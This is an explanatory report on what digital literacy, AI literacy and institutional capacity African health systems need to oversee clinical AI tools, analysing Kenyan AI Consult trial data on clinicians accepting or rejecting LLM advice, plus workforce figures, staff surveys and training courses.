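# Digital literacy and institutional capacity for the safe use of AI in African healthcare

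## What safe use of AI asks of health workers, patients and institutions

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now advise clinicians, community health workers and patients in several African countries. Some comment on a clinician's notes, some read X-rays or guide ultrasound scans, and some answer patients' questions by phone. All of them are sometimes wrong, so they need oversight, meaning that people check their output and can correct or stop the tool. In a large hospital in a rich country, specialists, an IT department and a device regulator can do this work. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, it falls first to a health worker with no doctor in the building, supported by institutions that are often short of staff, money and legal powers.

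### Who delivers primary care

Doctors are scarce in the region. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the report of a Kenyan trial, put the figure at about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Knight, Bienhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*, arrived at nearly the same number for 2023 (2.9 per 10,000, with an uncertainty range of 2.2 to 4.5) and also counted the other health workers. Their estimates per 10,000 people, leaving out pharmacists and dentists, are these:

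| | Doctors | Nurses | Midwives | Community health workers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.9 | 14.5 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kenya | 3.0 | 20.6 | 0.2 | 18.5 | 13.4 |
| Nigeria | 1.7 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| Rwanda | 9.5 | 11.9 | 1.3 | 34.6 | 3.6 |
| Niger | 0.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| High-income countries | 36.5 | 121.8 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 313.8 |

Nurses outnumber doctors five to one across the region. Community health workers (CHWs), who have short training and give basic care and referrals in the community, outnumber doctors by more than three to one. Rich countries have hardly any CHWs. Knight and colleagues warn that a high number of CHWs is not good news in itself, because it can reflect either a commitment to primary care or the use of cheap labour in place of more skilled staff.

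Clinical officers are mid-level clinicians who diagnose, prescribe and refer, and they deliver much of primary care without a doctor. In Kenya, they hold a three-year diploma. The table does not show how many there are because its last column groups them with laboratory technicians, care aides and others. Nigeria has its own cadre, the community health extension worker (CHEW), who has about three years of training and does a different job from the lay CHW.

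According to *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026), a release from the World Health Organization's African office, the region had 5.72 million health workers in 2024, up from 4.3 million in 2018, but still only 46% of what it needs. *Africa’s Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains* (Larbie, 2026) reports faster growth over the same years among nurses (31%) and midwives (81%) than among doctors (26 to 27%). For the foreseeable future, the typical user of a clinical AI tool in the region will therefore not be a physician.

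### The tools

Clinical decision support is software that advises health workers on diagnosis, tests or treatment. Older systems run on fixed rules. Agweyu and colleagues note that in poorer countries these systems can help clinicians follow protocols, but that rigid logic and heavy data entry have limited their effect. Newer systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and comment on notes in ordinary language. One example is AI Consult, part of the electronic medical record (EMR) at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. LLMs can handle untidy free text, which rule-based systems mostly cannot, but they can also produce fluent statements that are false, an error called hallucination.

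Image-reading tools take a picture and return a score or a marked-up copy. In Ghana, the start-up Chestify AI supplies software that lays a heat map over a chest X-ray and flags possible tuberculosis or pneumonia, according to *Researchers in Africa are using AI to fill the global health care*, an opinion piece by Okolue, a pharmacy executive. The piece wrongly calls such systems large language models, whose output has to be checked differently. A clinician can check a heat map by looking at the marked area of the film, but checking written advice means consulting a guideline or going back to the patient.

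In guided ultrasound, AI assists the health worker during the scan. Okolue cites Makerere University's AI Health Lab in Uganda, which with its partners uses tools that let non-specialists, including community health workers, capture and interpret basic images of a fetus. The worker still has to scan well, because software can do little with a badly captured image. *Realising the potential of AI for diagnostics in Africa* (Apiko and Musoni, 2025) reports that only 19% of people in low- and lower-middle-income countries can get basic diagnostics beyond HIV and malaria tests at the primary care level, which explains the appeal of both AI image reading and guided ultrasound.

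Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs PROMPTS, a text-message service that uses AI, supported by human agents, to help answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers. A mother who asks a general-purpose chatbot the same questions does not have that human support.

### Digital literacy, AI literacy and institutional capacity

Suppose a nurse who has owned a smartphone for ten years asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 10 kg, and it answers 500 mg. The usual dose is 10 to 15 mg per kilogram, so the child should get 100 to 150 mg. Typing the question and finding the answer takes digital literacy, which is the ability to use devices, software and electronic records well enough to do one's work and judge what they show. This nurse has plenty of it, but the wrong dose looks just like a right one. Catching the mistake takes AI literacy, which means knowing what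 an AI tool can and cannot do, and being able to question, check and reject its output.

A health worker with enough clinical knowledge would also catch a chatbot's dosing error. But a nurse who has forgotten the dose can still be AI literate, if the nurse knows that chatbots get numbers wrong and checks the national guideline before giving the medicine. Health workers can also have digital literacy without AI literacy, or the reverse. A clinical officer who types with one finger, for example, might spot the error at once.

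Digital skills and AI literacy also depend on each other. A tool such as AI Consult works from what the clinician has typed, so poor record-keeping spoils its advice before anyone can judge it. Professional bodies have not agreed on one list of digital skills; WHO's *Competency frameworks and standards for digital health* surveys how different frameworks define them. There is some agreement on the level of AI literacy health workers need. *Digital Literacy in AI for Health*, from PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas, calls for health teams to understand the scope, limits and risks of AI, such as bias and loss of privacy, but does not aim to make them technical specialists. *Health professionals and the AI revolution* (Ikoona, 2026), a viewpoint in an African public health journal, goes further and counts AI literacy among a health professional's responsibilities, alongside ethical oversight.

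Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to its rejection. It is easily mistaken for low AI literacy, which means not knowing that the advice needs checking or how to check it. A health worker with automation bias may know both and still accept the advice at the end of a long shift with thirty people in the waiting room, so training may improve AI literacy without reducing automation bias. Alert fatigue is the opposite habit, in which a clinician who has seen too many trivial or mistaken warnings stops reading them and misses an important one. Deskilling, which develops more slowly than either, is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through reliance on a tool. It becomes apparent only when the tool is wrong or the power is out.

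While all of these describe people, institutional capacity describes organisations. It is the staff, skills, money, data and authority an organisation needs to choose, test, monitor and stop an AI tool. A clinic could employ ten AI-literate clinical officers and still have nobody who counts the tool's errors and nobody with the authority to turn it off. The Kenyan trial provides a small example of this capacity in practice. The trial gave AI Consult to half the clinical officers and withheld it from the rest, but a faulty EMR setting briefly opened the tool to some of those who were meant to work without it. Agweyu and colleagues report that the study team noticed, fixed the setting and logged 45 violations. The team could do this because someone was paid to monitor the access records.

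### One consultation, link by link

When a clinical officer at a Penda clinic sees a child with a fever, the officer enters the history, findings and provisional diagnosis in the EMR. The LLM receives those fields, with the patient's identifiers removed, without the officer having to prompt it. If the officer leaves out that the child had a convulsion that morning, the LLM's comments will be based on a milder illness than the child actually has.

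The tool then gives its advice. In the version Agweyu and colleagues tested, a green signal meant no issues, yellow meant minor ones and red meant a critical concern. Written instructions steered the model towards Kenya's national treatment guidelines. Without this adaptation to local guidelines, the advice may suit some other country. In *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?*, a review of 24 studies, Zhuang (2025) concludes that developers need to recalibrate tools trained on data from rich countries before they will work elsewhere. Apiko and Musoni point out that LLMs mainly serve English and other widely spoken languages of the Global North, which leaves out many CHWs and their patients.

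The officer then accepts, changes or ignores the advice, and remains responsible for the decision. AI literacy and automation bias both influence that choice. If the officer approves all the advice, every error in it reaches the treatment. Rejecting all of it means missing a correct warning about the convulsion and wasting the money the clinic spent on the tool.

Clinics also need to review records after consultations, because a clinical officer who sees one odd suggestion will probably dismiss it. A repeated error, such as the same mistake with every feverish infant, becomes visible only when someone reads several hundred records. Without such a review, the mistake recurs unnoticed. Penda already ran clinical audits, peer review and performance feedback through its EMR before the trial.

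Clinic audits can find errors, but they cannot show whether patients would have done just as well without the AI. Researchers therefore also have to test the tool against a large comparison group. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients, with six family physicians judging the outcomes and an independent safety board that could recommend stopping the study, but it was still too small to detect rare harms. Simulations after the trial suggested that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. Without such testing, a tool that does slight harm or slight good looks the same as one that does nothing. Researchers have to keep testing, because their results apply to the model version they studied and vendors replace versions quickly.

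A clinic that loses confidence in a tool can stop using it, but only a regulator with power over the whole market can make other clinics stop, by withdrawing approval. An ethics committee, two counties and the national science commission authorised the trial of AI Consult, but Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the tool fell outside its remit, so it had no approval to withdraw. Kenya is not unusual in lacking clear law on whether AI tools are medical devices. Apiko and Musoni cite an analysis of statutes in 12 African countries, which found that none mentioned AI or algorithms in its definition of a medical device.

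Finally, the patient, or in this case a parent, can object. During the consent process, trial staff told participants that clinicians would be using a tool with AI in it, and 322 eligible people declined to take part, though not necessarily because of the AI. Patients never saw the tool's screen, so they could not have known there was anything to object to unless someone told them. Patients also find out whether the treatment worked, and the research team phoned them on days 3 and 14 to ask. A clinic that doesn't call hears only from the patients who come back.

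A patient who uses a chatbot handles most of this chain alone. The patient describes the illness, reads the advice and decides whether to follow it, usually with no record for a clinic to review.

### Three premises

Where health workers lack digital literacy or institutions lack capacity, one response is to hold AI back until both are in place. The argument for waiting rests on three premises, each of which could be false even if the other two are true.

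One is that users who cannot judge AI output will adopt harmful advice. This claim about behaviour depends on the tool giving harmful advice often enough to matter, and on people with little AI literacy following it more often than better-prepared people would. If untrained workers mostly ignored the tool, or if trained ones followed bad advice just as readily, literacy would not be the safeguard it is assumed to be.

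The argument also assumes that the harm can outweigh the gain over unassisted care, which is often poor. Health workers in the region correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and give appropriate treatment in 40% "of those", according to WHO. Taken literally, only about a quarter of all patients get both the right diagnosis and the right treatment. Larbie, reporting a WHO presentation at the same forum, gives the 40% as a share of all patients, falling to 27% in complex cases involving several conditions. The two accounts cannot both be right, and they differ enough to affect any estimate of what AI might add. On either account, care could improve a lot, but AI could also do harm, because a worker who often misses the diagnosis unaided may be badly placed to notice when the machine misses it.

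Finally, countries have to be able to build the missing capacity in time. A short course on AI might take days, but developing a regulator that can examine software or expanding the workforce takes much longer. WHO reports that African governments have adopted a Health Workforce Agenda for 2026 to 2035, and still projects a shortage of 5.85 million health workers in 2030. Part of that shortage comes from a lack of money to pay staff, since about 943,000 trained health workers in the region had no job in 2024. How much delay is acceptable depends on what happens in the meantime. A ministry can postpone a national rollout, but it has much less control over the chatbots that nurses and patients can already use on their own phones.

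## How clinicians accept or reject AI advice in practice

One argument for withholding AI is that health workers who cannot judge its output will act on harmful advice. Researchers can test this if they have records of the clinician's first draft, the AI's advice and what the clinician then did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) examines such a sequence in Nigeria, where health workers could revise their care plans after LLM feedback. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya provide detailed counts of similar sequences for two quite different versions of AI Consult.

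### From a button to a traffic light

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when the clinician requested it. The clinician pressed a button in the EMR and chose a type of feedback, such as a long review of the whole case, a one-paragraph summary or a management plan. The tool used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, and displayed the answer in a text box, which the clinician could use or ignore. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study by Penda and OpenAI staff, report that clinicians often did not act on correct, actionable advice.

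Penda therefore rebuilt the tool without a button and launched the new version in January 2025. The EMR calls the LLM whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications) and moves to another part of the record. The LLM reads everything entered so far and returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

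A clinician who acknowledges a red alert can still leave the entry unchanged. If the clinician edits it, the LLM checks the record again and may return a less severe colour.

Much of the design work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first considered calling the LLM only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also produced red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues thought these alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' note-taking too drastically, so Penda made the threshold more lenient while keeping red alerts for missing vital signs. Early on, acknowledging one red alert also made the LLM check the half-written next section, which set off another red alert. Engineers fixed this to prevent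 alert fatigue.

Yellow alerts can also change a diagnosis. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought he had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert, which she could have ignored, advising a heart check because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, but this is one officer's impression and needs to be checked against counts.

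### What reached the notes in 2024

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the button version. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which the clinician had asked for the long review, comparing the clinician's first notes, the AI's answer and the final notes. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that the long review made up 15% of requests over eight months, against 61% for the short summary. Clinicians may have treated the short summaries differently.

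Reviewers had a safety concern about 547 (37%) of the clinicians' own first notes, most often an inappropriate medicine or a failure to consider an important diagnosis. They rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 137 notes.

The LLM's management advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits. Hallucinations appeared in 50 answers (3.4%), and some were easy for a local clinician to spot. The LLM interpreted "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

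Actively harmful advice was more than twice as common as hallucination. Reviewers found it in 115 answers (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major concern. Most often, the answer recommended an inappropriate medicine or omitted a diagnosis, errors that are harder to notice than a garbled abbreviation. Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 answers and found none unsafe. The difference is too large to be due to chance and more likely reflects how the answers were assessed. Penda's staff gave each answer one overall score, so a good answer with one bad item could still score well, whereas the later panel looked for any harmful recommendation.

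In 917 visits (62%), the clinician changed nothing in response to the AI. In the other 552, the clinician changed the record. Harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In a separate count that also came to 67 visits, clinicians fully removed a risk that had been in the first notes after reading the AI's advice. These visits make up 12.1% of the 552 changed records. Clinicians partly removed a risk in another 51 visits, for a total of 118. In their abstract, Agweyu and colleagues mistakenly describe all 118 as fully mitigated and attach the 12.1% to them, as their full results show.

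Scaled to 1,000 visits of this kind, the results are as follows:

| What reviewers found | Of 1,469 visits | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 | 372 |
| Initial risk fully removed after AI advice | 67 | 46 |
| Initial risk partly removed after AI advice | 51 | 35 |
| Initial risk left in place despite helpful advice | 362 | 246 |
| Actively harmful AI advice | 115 | 78 |
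| Harmful advice fully adopted | 25 | 17 |
| Harmful advice partly adopted | 42 | 29 |

Clinicians reduced a risk in about 80 visits per 1,000 and adopted harmful advice in about 46, counting both full and partial cases. Counting only full cases, the figures are 46 and 17. Both comparisons favour the tool, but they give mild and deadly risks equal weight. The study also had no comparison group, so some clinicians might have corrected their notes without the tool. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

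The largest group in the lower part of the table is the 246 visits per 1,000 in which the AI gave helpful guidance but the clinician kept to the risky plan. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of beneficial advice and 58% of harmful advice, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice. The 22% seems to be 118 of the roughly 540 visits that began with a risk. Excluding those in which the AI offered no helpful guidance raises the figure only to about 25%.

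A better reason to doubt the contrast is that a clinician who does nothing can raise the adoption rate for bad advice and lower it for good advice. When the researchers audited the harmful answers rated as major, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing an incorrect test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. If an officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, the AI approves it and the officer changes nothing, the bad advice ends up in the final notes and can count as adopted. If the AI objects and the officer changes nothing, good advice counts as ignored. The audit covered only the major cases, and one reviewer had contributed 10 of those 37, so nobody knows how much of the gap this explains. But the figures don't show that clinicians found bad advice more persuasive.

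### The 2025 trial

The randomised trial tested how the traffic-light version affected patients' health as well as paperwork. Agweyu and colleagues assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, across 16 clinics, from April to July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had learned from the alerts would probably still be influenced by them when treating patients without the tool. The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 enrolled patients, leaving out those who had dropped out of contact or had seen more than one officer.

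The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem, ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death. Two family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but this interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. A smaller benefit could easily go undetected, and many patients in primary care get better whatever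 the clinician does.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the physicians rated the AI group's notes higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, with adjusted odds ratios of 1.74, 1.71 and 1.68. These differences are large, but the ratings cover only what officers wrote. The EMR let officers copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a better written plan does not prove that the patient received better care.

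The groups did not differ measurably in some decisions that researchers could check against specific standards: correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and diagnoses of acute malnutrition in children. Antibiotic spending fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the LLM cost. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

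The trial found no sign that AI Consult harmed patients. It recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. These results are reassuring about common, serious harm but provide little evidence about rare harm.

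OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance, and two of the trial's co-authors hold stock options in Penda. The physicians who judged the outcomes were independent of both companies.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Public accounts of the trial report effects in opposite directions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, in which the AI group did slightly worse. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, a figure that comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. The unadjusted odds ratio is about 1.08.

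A result can reverse like this when the two groups draw their patients from different clinics. The following numbers are invented:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients come from Clinic B, where treatment fails more often for everyone. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes the distortion.

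The real trial had this kind of imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Randomising officers does not prevent this, because some see far more patients than others and they work at different clinics. The statistical model also accounted for differences between officers. If one officer has many failures, the raw total counts all of them in full, whereas the model attributes part of the excess to that officer.

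Agweyu and colleagues do not give failure rates by clinic, so readers cannot tell which clinics or officers reversed the result. Their estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them. The adjusted figure is still the better guide to the tool's effect because it compares comparable groups. It translates to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

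### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, together 91.8%. It judged 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and the remaining 40 neutral. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The counts in the trial's flow diagram show which advice they followed:

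| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Officer's decision judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

Officers showed some ability to tell safe advice from unsafe advice. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice outright, compared with 22% of the safe advice, but fully followed about a fifth of each. Only 42 alerts were unsafe, so a few different decisions would change these percentages a good deal.

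The panel found only 284 of the 1,000 decisions (28.4%) clinically justified. This figure is hard to interpret as a judgment of the officers because Agweyu and colleagues do not define "justified" in the article. Their diagram shows only that the panel considered whether the decision to adhere, or not to adhere, was justified.

Judging by the totals, the panel seems largely to have approved decisions that matched its own opinion of the advice. It approved 180 cases of full adherence, and officers fully followed safe advice in the same number of cases. It approved 18 outright rejections, and officers rejected unsafe advice in 17 cases. The diagram does not show whether these are the same cases.

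On that reading, most of the unjustified decisions (487 of 716) came from officers who followed only part of the alert's advice. This group could include both an officer who corrected a dangerous dose but skipped a suggested blood test and one who ordered the test but left the dose unchanged, because the article does not separate them. Advice can also be safe without being necessary, and an officer may have known something about the patient that was not in the record. The 28.4% is good evidence that officers did less than the panel thought they should, but it does not mean that 72% of their decisions endangered patients.

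### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad

Oversight can fail when a clinician rejects good advice or accepts bad advice. Among the 1,000 red alerts, officers rejected safe advice 206 times and followed unsafe advice, at least in part, 25 times. If partly followed safe advice also counts as a failure, the first number rises to 738. Under-using safe advice was therefore much more common than following unsafe advice, largely because so little of the advice was unsafe.

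A clinician who ignores a correct warning leaves the patient roughly where they would have been without the tool, but accepting a wrong recommendation can leave the patient worse off. A clinic deciding whether the tool is safe to use therefore has more reason to study the 25 cases where clinicians accepted wrong advice than the 206 where they rejected correct advice, which matter more for judging how much benefit is being missed.

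In both studies, clinicians let harmful advice through at least partly in about six cases out of ten (67 of 115 in 2024, and 25 of 42 in the trial). The results for good advice differed widely. In 2024, clinicians reduced the risk in roughly a quarter of the visits where the AI offered useful help, while in the trial, officers at least partly followed 78% of the safe red alerts. The new design may well have helped, because a short warning that the officer must acknowledge is harder to ignore than a suggestion buried in several paragraphs. However, the researchers measured different things, and a clinician can follow part of an alert without removing the risk behind it.

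Obong'o and colleagues examined why 42 Penda staff, most of them clinical officers, made such choices when using the button version. Some did not ask for advice because the case looked familiar. This is risky because a clinician who has misread a case may feel as sure as one who has read it correctly. Clinicians don't have to ask for advice in the traffic-light version, but a confident clinician can still dismiss the alert.

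Other reasons had more to do with the advice itself. Staff said that the AI sometimes recommended medicines not available in Kenya, or tests that clinics at their level did not usually perform. Its advice could also differ from the national protocol, for example on fluids for a dehydrated patient or on medicines for diabetes. An officer who skips an unavailable test but follows the rest of the advice is using sensible judgement. However, a few unsuitable recommendations can also make clinicians less willing to follow the next one, even when it is right.

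Time also mattered. Clinicians preferred short answers, and a weak network could delay the tool's reply. Nine clinicians thought the tool might lengthen consultations, while 13 said it saved time they would have spent seeking a colleague's opinion. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves little time to question the advice in a pop-up.

In the safety review, most visits ended with the notes unchanged. Dislike of the tool does not seem to have been a major reason, since clinicians rated 31% of the answers and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. Some clinicians probably welcomed an answer because it agreed with them, or learned from it without changing that patient's plan. In either case, approval ratings are a poor measure of oversight.

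The interviews are less useful for understanding why clinicians accept bad advice, because people can seldom report an error they did not notice. One possible reason is that clinicians use AI for reassurance. Ten clinicians said they consulted the tool occasionally, often to confirm a decision. If the tool confirms a wrong decision, the clinician has less reason to reconsider it, and the final notes look the same as they would after an ordinary mistake.

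The traffic-light version can give the same false reassurance through a green tick. The trial's review of red alerts could not detect this because it excluded visits in which the LLM raised no alarm. In Korom and colleagues' earlier study of 39,849 visits, physicians rated a sample of records and found treatment errors in about a third of the cases that the LLM had marked green for treatment. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the true figure is uncertain.

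Automation bias may account for some of the bad advice that officers accepted, but the records do not show whether an officer knew enough to recognise the advice as bad. Penda warned its clinicians at orientation that the first version could make errors, but harmful advice still reached their notes. Knowing that an AI can be wrong is not enough to identify which answers are wrong.

Clinicians caught mistakes when they knew the subject. Four interviewees said the AI had misidentified medicines, and one said it could classify Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, as an antibiotic.

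## What health workers know about AI and what training changes

AI literacy courses aim to add an understanding of AI tools to clinicians' medical knowledge. They make care safer only if health workers lack that understanding, and if gaining it changes what they do when a tool gives wrong advice.

### Surveys in Cameroon, Egypt and Nigeria

*Healthcare providers' perception and knowledge of the use of artificial intelligence* (Itoe, Bomba and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 494 staff at seven health facilities in Cameroon's Limbe and Buea districts from February to June 2024. Six in ten were nurses and 8% were doctors. Interviewers asked the questions in person, so the survey also reached people who ignore online forms. About 83% had heard of AI and 52.8% had used an AI tool.

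Itoe and colleagues rated 43.1% of respondents as having good knowledge of AI in healthcare, which meant scoring at least 6 out of 11 points on four questions. Only 36% had received any training in AI. Although 94.1% thought training was important, this includes the 10.5% who called it "slightly important". Two-thirds called it "quite" or "extremely" important. When asked about the main challenges, 308 of the 494 respondents named job losses and 277 named a lack of understanding of the technology.

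The article's text describes staff with tertiary education as less ready to adopt AI than those with secondary education, but its counts show the opposite (49% against 22%). This error could mislead anyone deciding whom to train.

The Egyptian figures look worse because of how they were scored. *Perception and awareness of healthcare professionals toward the applications of artificial intelligence* (Azzam, El-Morsy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 367 professionals, with an average age of 27, through hospitals' WhatsApp groups and online forums from January to June 2024. The average respondent answered about two-thirds of the knowledge questions correctly, but the article reports that 68.7% had "sub-optimal" knowledge. It split respondents at the median score, which was 5 out of 7, and evidently counted people who scored exactly 5 as sub-optimal. Splitting any group this way would label at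 least half of it sub-optimal, however much its members knew. The finding that 52.9% had negative attitudes comes from the same kind of split and means very little.

For *Perception of artificial intelligence and machine learning applications*, Adigwe and Onavbavba (2026) collected 404 questionnaires in six Nigerian states between March and August 2023, before Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult. Pharmacists were the largest group, and 68% of respondents were 30 or younger. The questionnaire asked for opinions on 23 statements. Two-thirds of respondents agreed, for example, that AI can help physicians make accurate decisions. Adigwe and Onavbavba conclude from such answers that the workforce is ready for AI on a large scale. But a pharmacist can believe that AI will speed up drug discovery without ever having used AI or corrected its output.

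These surveys provide little information about the people who deliver primary care without a doctor. The Nigerian one was open to CHEWs but grouped them with radiographers and paramedics among 52 "others". The figures on use are also probably out of date. *The Verification Gap* (Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues, May 2026) found that 99.7% of 373 medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan used AI. The participants were involved in research or academic work, which makes them more likely to use AI than ward nurses, but chatbot use can also grow a lot in two years.

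### Why knowledge scores say little about catching errors

The Egyptian questionnaire tested whether respondents knew the main subfields of AI and had heard of specialised tools for reading scans. A nurse could answer these questions correctly and still give a child the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice. They measure knowledge of AI, but nobody has shown that this knowledge protects patients. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Nursing*, a scoping review that included no African studies, found one study that compared health workers' knowledge of AI with the safety culture where they worked. That study surveyed them only once, so it could not show whether either affected the other.

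Self-ratings are weaker still. Someone who has accepted bad advice ten times without noticing may honestly report being good at judging AI.

Health workers who complete Innovate Health Africa's online Digital Health Literacy Self-Assessment Tool (DHLSAT) receive a profile in one of four tiers (Practitioner, Explorer, Innovator or Expert), with recommendations for further learning. They can send the profile to employers. *Innovate Health Africa's DHLSAT* (Alexander, 2026) describes the tool as scientifically validated but gives no validation data. The topics it lists include data governance, bioinformatics and climate change, but not how to check AI advice. The tool may well help people decide what to study, but employers should not treat an "Expert" profile as evidence that a health worker can catch a wrong dose in AI advice.

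Gaps in health workers' digital literacy are large. Alexander cites studies in Ethiopia in which only about half of health workers had sufficient digital literacy, with wider gaps in rural and poorer areas. Owning a device is a poor guide to digital literacy, since 98% of the staff in Limbe and Buea, Cameroon, had one.

A proper test of error-catching would give clinicians a mixture of right and wrong AI advice and count two things: how much of the wrong advice they reject, and how much of the right advice they reject along with it. Suppose three clinicians each judge 20 recommendations, of which five are wrong:

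| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0 points |
| Rejects everything | 5 of 5 (100%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | 0 points |
| Checks each item | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 67 points |

The difference between the percentage of unsafe advice and the percentage of safe advice that clinicians reject shows how well they can tell the two apart. Counting only the errors they catch would give the top score to a clinician who rejects everything. In the Kenyan trial's review of red alerts, officers rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, a difference of 18 points. This was not designed as a test of the officers, and only 42 alerts were unsafe, but it is closer to what a ministry needs to know than any of the survey results.

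### The courses on offer

WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office, whose region includes Egypt and Sudan, has an AI literacy initiative for professionals who work with displaced people and families living under war. Mona Elbabary, the epidemiologist who runs it, advises clinicians and emergency officers to know where data goes and what they may share, to ask whether a tool trained in rich countries is relevant to the patient, to be aware that LLMs hallucinate and carry biases, and to practise writing prompts. BMJ Future Health's *The epidemiologist teaching healthcare professionals to question AI* (2026) reports this advice but not the course hours, the number of people trained or any test results.

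Innovate Health Africa also runs training in digital health and works with more than 30 partners in over six countries. Alexander's evidence of its effect is testimonials from users. One community health worker credits the organisation's guidance for a project that now reaches more than 10,000 people a month, but that figure doesn't measure anyone's skill. Penda followed its orientation sessions with on-the-job coaching.

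Among the staff in Limbe and Buea, 36% had received some training. It seems to have been mostly informal, which is the word Itoe and colleagues use for it. Colleges could reach people earlier, but they need teachers who know the subject. In a review of nursing education that was not specific to Africa, El-Banna (2025) found that many programmes lacked both a standard AI curriculum and training for faculty.

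The best-documented course for a setting short of doctors comes from Pakistan, where physicians in two trials completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. At Penda's median of 11 minutes per consultation, each officer who attended such a course would spend the equivalent of about 110 consultations in training. A ministry that trained 10,000 health workers this way would need 200,000 hours of their working time and would also have to pay instructors.

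### What a course should teach

Elbabary's four points are a sensible start. Her advice on prompts matters most for people who use chatbots, because the current AI Consult needs no prompting. For tools like AI Consult, the equivalent skill is keeping complete records. Clinicians should consider what information the AI was not given before they judge whether its answer is right.

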